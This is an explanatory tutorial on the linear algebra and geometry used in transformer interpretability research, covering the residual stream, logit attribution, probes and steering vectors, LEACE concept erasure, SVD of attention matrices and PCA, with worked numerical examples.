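# Linear algebra and high-dimensional geometry for interpretability research

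## Vectors and matrices inside a transformer

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Most of it now concerns large language models, which convert text into long lists of numbers and then repeatedly multiply, add and rescale those lists. Linear algebra is the mathematics of such lists and of the tables of numbers that transform them. Researchers use it to ask where in a network a piece of information sits, which component put it there and whether the output depends on it. They also need high-dimensional geometry because the lists are long. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still commonly studied, keeps 768 numbers for each word or word fragment, and larger models keep several thousand. Intuitions from two or three dimensions often fail at these sizes.

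### Vectors, lengths and angles

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, called its coordinates. The vector (3, 4) has two coordinates and can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point 3 steps right and 4 steps up. Computers store the list, but the arrow makes it easier to reason about lengths and angles. Adding two vectors means adding their matching coordinates, so (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (4, 2). With arrows, this means placing the tail of the second at the tip of the first. Multiplying a vector by a number stretches or shrinks the arrow, and a negative number also reverses it.

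The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, so (3, 4) · (2, 1) = 6 + 4 = 10. A vector's norm, written ‖x‖, is its length, the square root of its dot product with itself. For (3, 4) that is √(9 + 16) = 5, and for (2, 1) it is √5, about 2.24. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine similarity, here 10 / (5 × 2.24) ≈ 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means that they point in opposite directions, and 0 means that they are at right angles, or orthogonal, like (3, 4) and (−4, 3).

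Doubling (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles its dot product with the other vector to 20 but leaves the cosine at 0.89. The dot product depends on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, while the cosine depends only on the angle. Interpretability papers use both measures, and a result found with one may not hold for the other.

Below, a direction is a vector of length one. Dividing (3, 4) by its norm gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of a vector with a direction measures how far the vector extends along that direction. For example, (2, 1) · (0.6, 0.8) = 2.

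### Matrices as maps

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns one vector into another, possibly of a different length. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1) turns three-dimensional vectors into two-dimensional ones. Each output coordinate is the dot product of one row with the input, so the input (3, 4, 1) gives (3 + 2, 4 − 1) = (5, 3). The output is also always a weighted sum of the columns, with the input coordinates as weights: 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) + 1(2, −1) = (5, 3). A matrix map is linear, so the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. Applying one matrix after another is the same as applying a single matrix, their product.

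McCormick's online tutorial *Reading and Writing with Projections* uses a stereo to show how a vector can hold values along directions that do not match its coordinate axes. The bass is set to 0.8 along the direction (0.94, 0.34), and the volume to 0.5 along (−0.36, 0.93). Multiplying each direction by its setting and adding the results gives (0.57, 0.74), and neither of these numbers is the bass or volume setting. Dot products with the two directions recover 0.79 for the bass and 0.48 for the volume. The small errors arise mostly because the directions are not quite perpendicular, so each setting slightly affects the other's reading. Adding −0.2 times the bass direction turns the bass down by 0.2 and barely changes the volume reading. A transformer changes its vectors in much the same way, by adding to them.

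### One token's path

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) sets out its equations for Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, whose design many others follow. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table holds one vector of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary, where d is the width of the model. The model looks up the vector for each token in the text, and that vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position.

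The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Every block works on a rescaled copy of the stream and adds its output to the original:

h(i+1) = h(i) + F(RMSNorm(h(i)))

Here h(i) is the stream before block i, and F is whatever that block computes. The name "pre-norm" refers to the order of operations, with the rescaling before the block. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is the same as

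RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

The output has length √d whatever the length of the input. The input (3, 4) gives 1.41 × (3, 4) / 5 ≈ (0.85, 1.13). The model also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sun and colleagues leave the gain out of the formula because the next step is always a matrix multiplication, and multiplying the gain into that matrix gives the same result.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block contains several heads, and each head has matrices that map the normalised stream at every position to a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors, often with 64 or 128 coordinates each. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then divides each result by the square root of the number of coordinates in a key. Softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by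 their sum, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head averages the value vectors with those weights, and another matrix maps the average back to width d.

Textbooks usually concatenate the heads' results into one long vector and multiply it by a single large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits that matrix into one piece per head and shows that the result is identical to each head adding its own output to the stream independently. Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from that paper, including the terms "reads from" for when a block multiplies the stream by an input matrix and "writes to" for when it adds a result to the stream.

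The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each position separately. It maps the normalised stream to a vector typically three or four times as long, applies a non-linear function to the coordinates, and maps the result back to width d. Because the function is non-linear, the block's output for two pieces of information together can differ from the sum of its outputs for each alone.

After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and applies the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's vector is that token's logit, a raw score. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

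Older models, GPT-2 among them, use LayerNorm in place of RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, put the two formulas side by side. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation σ:

LayerNorm(h) = gain × (h − μ) / σ + bias

The vector (1, 2, 6) has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, so before gain and bias LayerNorm gives (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, 3.70, and gives (0.27, 0.54, 1.62). When the mean is already zero, the two normalisation steps are the same. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and in their tests on translation, image and other tasks RMSNorm performed about as well while cutting running time by 7 to 64 percent. The subtraction is a minor nuisance for interpretability because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, it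 is a linear map that removes one fixed dimension. The division is harder to handle because the divisor depends on the whole vector.

### The stream as a sum

Since every block only adds, the final stream is the embedding plus the output of every block:

h(final) = embedding + output of block 1 + output of block 2 + … + output of the last block

Whatever a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block adds something that cancels it. If an early block writes with the matrix W_out and a later block reads with the matrix W_in, the product W_in W_out therefore gives the connection between the two, however many blocks lie between them. Elhage and colleagues called such products virtual weights and used them to relate distant components. In the simplest case, a model with no blocks, the logits come from the unembedding matrix times the embedding matrix. Such a model can only learn which token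 tends to follow which, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". The same product appears as one term in every larger transformer.

The sum does not make the whole network linear. Each block computes its output from the current value of the stream, so changing an early term generally changes the later ones too.

Some recent models do not use a plain sum. DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps four parallel streams, with small learned matrices that control which streams a block reads, which it writes to and how the streams mix. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report, an unconstrained version of this scheme often became numerically unstable in training, so the model restricts the mixing matrices to non-negative entries with rows and columns that sum to one. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found little mixing in layers 22 to 42 of the trained model. Switching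 it off there raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.9 percent, while switching it off in layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41 percent. A decomposition into block outputs still exists for such a model, but each output passes through all the later mixing matrices before it reaches the total, and those matrices vary with the token.

Attention Residuals, from the Kimi team, depart further from the original design. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes each layer as receiving a weighted average of the embedding and earlier layer outputs, with softmax weights that differ from layer to layer. The layers therefore don't share a single running total.

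### Splitting a logit into contributions

In the standard design a logit is a dot product with a normalised sum, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. If w is the unembedding vector of a token (with the final gain multiplied in) and ρ is the root mean square of the final stream, then

logit = (w · embedding + w · output of block 1 + … + w · output of the last block) / ρ

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. It grew out of the logit lens, a 2020 technique that applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents direct logit attribution as the logit lens applied to individual components, including single heads and neurons.

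For example, a one-layer model of width 2 might have an embedding of (1, 0), an attention block that adds (1, 1) and a feed-forward block that adds (1, 3). The final stream is then (3, 4) and ρ is 3.54. For a token whose unembedding vector is (1, 2), the logit is 11 / 3.54 = 3.11. The embedding contributes 0.28 of this, attention 0.85 and the feed-forward block 1.98.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. Each prompt listed twelve sentences with arbitrary labels, then a new sentence for the model to label. The paper decomposed the difference between the correct label's logit and the wrong label's, which equals the difference in their log-probabilities. This difference averaged +0.68 nats, which makes the correct label about twice as likely as the wrong one. Attention contributed +0.66 in the last six layers and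 +0.14 in layers 21 to 29, while the late feed-forward blocks contributed −0.11. The sum of all the parts matched the model's output to within 0.045 nats on average.

The attribution credits whichever component wrote last, even if the information came from an earlier one. When Gao and Gao switched the prompt so that the other label became correct, the heads in layers 21 to 29 accounted for only about a quarter of the direct change in the answer. But in a separate experiment on six-example prompts, copying the outputs of just twenty of those heads into the original run produced 60 percent of the change. Much of what these heads write reaches the answer through later blocks, so the attribution counts it as the contribution of those blocks.

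The denominator ρ raises a different problem, because removing a component changes ρ. The formula is exact for the run that produced ρ, and since all tokens share the same ρ, dividing by it cannot change which token scores highest. But the formula poorly predicts the effect of removing a component. In the example above, removing the feed-forward block leaves the stream at (2, 1), with a ρ of 1.58 and a logit of 2.53. The logit falls by 0.58, while the attribution suggested a fall of 1.98. Holding the denominator at its original value is still common practice. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does this for LayerNorm's standard deviation and calls the result an approximation.

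*READ* (2026), a paper on attribution in a video classifier, shows that this practice gives credit to components that only lengthen the stream, even though the normalisation cancels the extra length and leaves every logit unchanged. If one more block added (3, 4) to the stream above, the logit would stay at 3.11, but the new block would be credited with half of it. In the video model, 32 to 44 percent of the readout direction lay along the stream and so could not affect the logit. To correct the attribution, *READ* averages the logit's sensitivity over the path along which each block moves the stream. This takes more computation and seems worthwhile mainly where blocks move the stream a long way.

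### Features as directions

Unlike direct logit attribution, three other common tools need a theory of what the vectors mean. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the stream. The simplest probe takes a dot product with one learned direction and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the stream during a run to change the model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise.

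All three rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the working assumption that a network represents features of its input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and co-authors, and counts 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

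There are good reasons to expect networks to represent at least some features as directions. Networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which handle directions easily, and normalisation discards a vector's length, so information is more likely to survive it if encoded in a direction. Probes have repeatedly found single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and moving the residual stream along them changes the model's behaviour accordingly. But a search for a direction can also fail because researchers chose the feature badly. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent.

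Researchers disagree about what the hypothesis claims. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates two meanings. The first is that each feature has a one-dimensional direction. The second is that features behave linearly, so that two features together give the sum of their vectors and a stronger feature gives a longer vector. Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong form, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models place on a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well enough to be useful. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, but it gives no assurance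 that a new feature, or a feature in a new model, will be a direction. The mathematical proofs that Lee and colleagues review do not provide that assurance either, since they cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding, and most probing and steering happens in the middle of the network.

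## Projecting onto a direction and removing it

Suppose a model stores the sentiment of a sentence along a direction r in the residual stream. A researcher can split a residual stream vector x into a part along r and a remainder, then measure the part along r to read the sentiment, or remove it to see how the output changes.

The part along r is some multiple a of r, and the natural choice of a is the one that leaves the shortest remainder. Since r has length one, the squared length of the remainder is

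‖x − ar‖² = ‖x‖² − 2a(r · x) + a²

This is smallest when a = r · x. The projection of x on r is therefore (r · x)r, and directional ablation subtracts it:

x' = x − (r · x)r

For r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, the projection is (1.2, 1.6) and ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6). This remainder has a dot product of 0 with r, and its dot product with any vector perpendicular to r is the same as x's. The formula only works if r has length one. With r = (3, 4), it would subtract (30, 40), which must be divided by r · r = 25 to get the correct projection, (1.2, 1.6).

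A reading of zero isn't always neutral. If the reading along r averages 5 on ordinary text, ablation gives every activation an unusual reading of zero. Subtracting (r · (x − μ))r instead, where μ is the average activation, sets the reading to its average.

### Several directions at once

To remove several directions, put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Any vector in their subspace has the form Vc, where c lists how much of each column to use. The remainder x − Vc is shortest when it is perpendicular to every column, so Vᵀ(x − Vc) = 0. Here Vᵀ is V with rows and columns swapped, and multiplying by it takes the dot product with each column. Solving for c gives

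c = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀx, projection = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀx

where ⁻¹ marks the inverse, the matrix that undoes another. The entries of VᵀV are the dot products between the columns. If the columns have length one and are mutually perpendicular (orthonormal), VᵀV changes nothing and drops out. Writing U for such a matrix, the projection is UUᵀx and the ablation is x − UUᵀx.

A common mistake is to ablate overlapping directions one after another. Suppose r1 = (1, 0, 0), r2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (0, 1, 0). Ablating r1 changes nothing, because x has no component along it. Ablating r2 then subtracts 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 0), which introduces a component of −0.48 along r1. In the opposite order, the result is (0, 0.36, 0), which still has a component of 0.29 along r2. The subspace formula gives c = (−0.75, 1.25) and a projection of (0, 1, 0), which equals x, so removing the span of both directions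 leaves the zero vector.

A related mistake is to use VVᵀ when the directions overlap. For x = (1, 0, 0), this subtracts (1.36, 0.48, 0), which is larger than x itself, because it counts the shared part of r1 and r2 twice.

The coefficients c = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀx also correct the reading errors in McCormick's stereo, where the bass and volume directions were not quite perpendicular. Plain dot products gave slightly wrong settings, while this formula gives exactly 0.8 and 0.5. It computes the bass setting as the dot product of x with a vector perpendicular to the volume direction. This vector is tilted slightly away from the bass direction, so the best vector for reading the bass setting differs from the vector along which it was written, even with only two directions and no noise.

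### Three directions from the same labels

Researchers usually have to estimate r from examples, such as activations from positive and negative reviews. The simplest estimate is the difference of class means, Δ = μ1 − μ0. Logistic regression instead searches for weights w and an offset b for which 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))) is close to 1 on positive examples and close to 0 on negative ones. A third estimate corrects the mean difference for the spread within each class:

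w = Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0)

Σ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates within a class, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Statisticians call this estimate Fisher's linear discriminant.

The correction can be large. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class, and the class means differ by (1, 0). Then Σ⁻¹Δ is proportional to (1, −0.9), about 42 degrees away from the mean difference. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it can't separate them on its own, but it shares most of its random variation with the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes that shared variation and reduces the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19. For Gaussian classes of equal size, accuracy rises from 69 to 87 percent.

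Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds this corrected direction, given unlimited data and classes with equal covariance. Real probing data rarely come close to those conditions. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so researchers add a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible. A logistic probe can usually separate its training examples perfectly in this case, and with little or no penalty on large weights, it tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes.

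The angle between the logistic and mean-difference directions depends on the concept and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between them for compassion in two models. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. The logistic direction also depends more on which examples are used for training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. For the logistic probes, the two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 or 0.84, depending on the model, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference.

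### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers met this problem before language model researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls the vector that extracts a signal a filter, and the vector along which the signal appears in the data a pattern. In its simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second sensor removes the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0), because only the first sensor records the brain signal. Someone who mistook the filter for the pattern would wrongly conclude that the second sensor also records the brain signal.

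Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data turns it into the pattern, up to scale:

pattern ∝ Σ × filter

In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the filter is (1, 2), which puts twice as much weight on the coordinate that contains no class information. The covariance matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying it by the filter gives (0.42, 0), so the pattern again lies entirely on the informative coordinate. Multiplying Σ⁻¹Δ by Σ gives back Δ, so for two classes the mean difference Δ is the pattern and the corrected direction Σ⁻¹Δ is the filter. The two point the same way when Σ is a multiple of the identity (equal variances and no correlations), or in the special case where Σ only rescales Δ.

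Steering adds a vector to the stream, so the pattern is the natural one to use. In the 42-degree example, adding (1, 0) moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. Adding (1, −0.9) also lowers the second coordinate by 0.9, which makes the gap between the coordinates two standard deviations wider than the average for positive examples. Later layers then receive a vector unlike those they were trained on. This argument assumes that the mean difference, Δ, reflects only the concept. If the positive reviews are also longer, Δ reflects length too.

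Marks and Tegmark ran an early test of this on Llama 2 models. They computed directions from true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in, and added these directions to the stream while the model judged whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly. A score of 0 meant no effect, and a score of 1 meant the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For directions computed from the city statements, the mean difference scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

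Part of the gap may come from how they scaled the vectors. They chose each length so that adding the vector to an average false statement would make the probe score it like an average true one. For the logistic probe, that makes the added vector the projection of Δ onto the probe direction, which is never longer than Δ and is often shorter. The mean difference therefore often shifted the activations further. A strong effect also does not prove that a direction represents truth. A mean difference computed from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements in it, scored 0.70 in the smaller model, perhaps because true translations were also more likely text.

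Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for the strength of the push by comparing directions at strengths that disturbed next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. They computed the directions from (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a heavily corrected direction, and as λ grows the direction approaches the mean difference. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model.

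In all six combinations, reading worked best with λ near the average variance per coordinate. At that setting, a random positive example outscored a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ at least ten times larger, which brings the direction closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's effect.

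The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction had 27 to 56 percent more effect than either. But most of that gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the same kind of text that they steered. High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a direction will steer well. The evidence supports starting with the mean difference for steering and a regularised probe for reading, then testing each for that use.

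Filters and patterns also behave differently when the coordinates change. If a second model stored the same activations at twice the size, a steering vector would have to double, while a probe's weights would have to halve to give the same score. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their models and converted each kind of vector by its own rule. The converted probes achieved 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. The converted mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect, though some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truth and sentiment texts less well than neutral text.

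### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Ablating a probe's direction doesn't remove everything a linear probe can find. In the 42-degree example, removing (1, −0.9) leaves class means that still differ by 0.67, and a new probe reaches about 60 percent accuracy. To remove more, an older method called iterative nullspace projection repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran it for 20 rounds to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an early Google language model. This removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common class. Their own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removed 17 dimensions.

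LEACE relies on the fact that if every class has the same mean activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. The converse also holds. The first claim holds because replacing each class's scores by their average can't increase the expected value of a convex loss, and when the class means are equal, those averages are equal too. The class means are equal exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the label.

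Plain ablation of the mean difference satisfies the condition, but it may change the activations more than necessary. LEACE makes the smallest change, measured by average squared distance, that any linear map plus a constant shift can make. It whitens the data (rescales them to equal variance in all directions, without correlations), removes the directions that covary with the label, and undoes the whitening. For two classes the steps reduce to

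x' = x − Δ (w · (x − μ)) / (w · Δ), with w = Σ⁻¹Δ

LEACE therefore measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. Ordinary ablation uses one vector for both steps, so it is an orthogonal projection, meaning that each point moves perpendicular to the hyperplane it lands on. When the filter and pattern point in different directions, the points move at a slant to the hyperplane, and the projection is oblique.

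Belrose and colleagues use four points to show how LEACE can change the data less than ordinary ablation does. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the label +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the label −1, so the second coordinate equals the first plus the label. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so ordinary ablation sets the second coordinate to zero, and the average squared change is 2. LEACE computes the label as the second coordinate minus the first and subtracts it from the second coordinate. The points become (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the average squared change is 1.

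The choice of projection can alter a conclusion about the model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, refitting the eraser at each layer because earlier edits change later activations. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The orthogonal method alone would have made the model look far more dependent on parts of speech. However, oblique projections can lengthen vectors, as when (1, 0) became (1, 1) above. At some layers, repeated lengthening made the activations overflow, so the researchers blended in some of the orthogonal projection.

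The guarantee also doesn't prevent every linear probe from reading the concept. Suppose one class has scores of 1, 1 and −2 along some direction and the other has 0, 0 and 0. Both average zero, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. The guarantee covers only convex losses, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that neither accuracy nor ranking is one. The same paper notes that equal class means over a whole dataset don't imply equal means within each part of it. For example, gender could remain readable among nurses and among surgeons if the differences cancelled when the groups were pooled.

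Non-linear probes can recover much more. If one class has points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both means are zero and LEACE changes nothing, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. A transformer's later layers are non-linear and could use such information. *MANCE* (2026) applied LEACE and then matched the covariances of the classes, and a small neural network still predicted gender 14.8 percentage points above its floor.

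Non-linear erasers exist, but their measured success depends on which probes researchers try. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that during the development of one such method, neural-network probes fell to chance while a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, still reached about 80 percent. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested three families of non-linear probe on representations of biographies after erasing gender. The probes were only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear probe without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

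## Singular value decomposition and low-rank matrices

The singular value decomposition (SVD) requires only a matrix, not the labelled examples that probes and concept erasers need. For a weight matrix, it lists input directions, ranked by how much the matrix amplifies them, and gives the output direction that each one maps to.

### Input directions, gains and output directions

The SVD writes a matrix M as a product of three matrices, or equivalently as a sum:

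M = USVᵀ = s1u1v1ᵀ + s2u2v2ᵀ + …

The columns v1, v2, … of V are orthonormal input directions, and the columns u1, u2, … of U are orthonormal output directions. S is a diagonal matrix of gains s1, s2, …, the singular values, which are never negative and run from largest to smallest. Most textbooks write Σ for S, but Σ already stands for the covariance matrix in the formulas above. For an input x,

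Mx = s1(v1 · x)u1 + s2(v2 · x)u2 + …

Each term multiplies the component of x along one input direction by the gain and gives a vector along the matching output direction. The rank of M is the number of non-zero gains.

For example, let M have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). An input (a, b) of length one gives the output (3a, 4a + 5b), whose squared length is 25 + 40ab. The squared length reaches its maximum of 45 when a = b = 0.71. So v1 = (0.71, 0.71), the gain s1 is √45 = 6.71, and dividing the output by its length gives u1 = (0.32, 0.95). The perpendicular input v2 = (0.71, −0.71) has a gain of √5 = 2.24 and the output direction u2 = (0.95, −0.32). The first term of the sum is the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), the second is the matrix with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and they add up to M.

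McDougall's post *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* builds the decomposition for matrices of any size in the same way. Each step considers the unit inputs perpendicular to those already chosen and picks the one with the longest output. The post proves that the outputs are then perpendicular too. It also compares the terms to neurons in a feed-forward block, which also have an input direction and an output direction. But neurons are non-linear, and they usually outnumber the stream's dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. The post also uses the gains to describe what information the map loses. A gain of zero deletes a component of the input, and a gain near zero makes the component hard to recover, because undoing the map means dividing by the gain, which magnifies any noise.

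### The best low-rank approximation

No matrix of rank k or less is closer to M than the sum of the first k terms of M's singular value decomposition. This result, the Eckart–Young theorem, holds whether distance is measured by the Frobenius norm or the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of squared gains. The spectral norm is the largest gain. In the example, the squared entries of M add up to 50, and keeping only the first term leaves a squared error of 5. Keeping the second row of M and setting the first to zero also gives a rank-one matrix, but its squared error is 9.

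To prove the result for the spectral norm, take any matrix B of rank k. Since B has only k independent output directions, it must send some unit vector x in the (k+1)-dimensional span of v1 to v(k+1) to zero. For that x, (M − B)x equals Mx, which has length at least s(k+1) because M has at least that gain on every direction in the span. No B can therefore have an error below s(k+1), and the first k terms of the SVD achieve exactly that error.

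Both norms weight all input directions equally. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the best approximation to a matrix under either norm may not best preserve the matrix's effect in the model.

### What an attention head can read and write

In GPT-2 small, the product W_O W_V of a head's output and value matrices has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but it has at most 64 non-zero singular values because the value vectors have only 64 coordinates (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024, *Talking Heads*). The head's values therefore depend on at most 64 dimensions of the residual stream, and the head writes to at most 64. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) appends a constant 1 to the input so that one matrix includes the biases, which raises the rank of the value-output matrix to 65.

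The query-key matrix W_QᵀW_K also has rank at most 64. Before scaling, the attention score of a current token x for an earlier token y is

x · (W_QᵀW_K y) = s1(u1 · x)(v1 · y) + s2(u2 · x)(v2 · y) + …

Each term pairs a query-side direction with a key-side direction, and it raises the score when x points along the first and y along the second. If the matrix M above were a query-key matrix, x = (0, 1) and y = (1, 0) would have a score of 4, with 4.5 from the first term and −0.5 from the second. Researchers decompose the product of the query and key matrices because the individual matrices can change in compensating ways without altering any score.

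Llama and many other recent models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the query-key matrix between two tokens varies with the distance between them. *SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the matrix's rank still cannot exceed the head's dimension. It also shows that the head reads from the same subspaces at every distance, because the rotation comes after the projection, although the pairing of directions within those subspaces changes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) applies suitable rotations to the token vectors first, so that one query-key matrix works for all distances.

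### Eigenvalues and the copying test

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, so that Mx = λx, where λ is its eigenvalue. This requires the input and output to belong to the same space, so a feed-forward input matrix that maps 768 coordinates to 3,072 has singular values but no eigenvalues. Even a square matrix can have eigenvalues that differ from its singular values. The example M has eigenvalues 5 and 3, with eigenvectors (0, 1) and (1, −2) that aren't perpendicular, while its singular values are 6.71 and 2.24. For a covariance matrix, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, the eigenvalues and singular values are the same.

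Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts, and eigenvalues also show whether the output points back along the input. Elhage and colleagues needed the second property in 2021 to test whether a head copies, meaning that it raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. They multiplied the embedding, value, output and unembedding matrices into one map from the vocabulary to itself:

W_U W_O W_V W_E

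*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) starts its analysis of heads from the same product and a similar one for queries and keys. A positive eigenvalue means attending to some weighted mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture. Elhage and colleagues summarised a head by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values.

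With a vocabulary of two tokens, a perfect copying head has the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). A head that always promotes the other token has the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both matrices have singular values of 1 and 1, so these cannot distinguish the two heads. The eigenvalues are 1 and 1 for the copying head, which gives a score of 1, and 1 and −1 for the other head, which gives a score of 0.

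A score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the head copies every token. The matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1. The score is quick to compute even though GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, because the 64 by 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full product.

### Principal component analysis

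Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the SVD to data. Suppose the rows of a matrix X are n activations with their mean subtracted, and X = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions in decreasing order of variance, and the variance along the i-th component is sᵢ²/n. For the points (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1), the components are (0.71, 0.71), with variance 8, and (0.71, −0.71), with variance 2, so the first explains 80 percent of the variance. Participation ratios and other measures of how many dimensions the activations occupy are also computed from these variances.

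Subtracting the mean is essential. If we added (10, 0) to every point without subtracting the new mean, the first direction would lie within two degrees of (1, 0) and mostly describe the mean.

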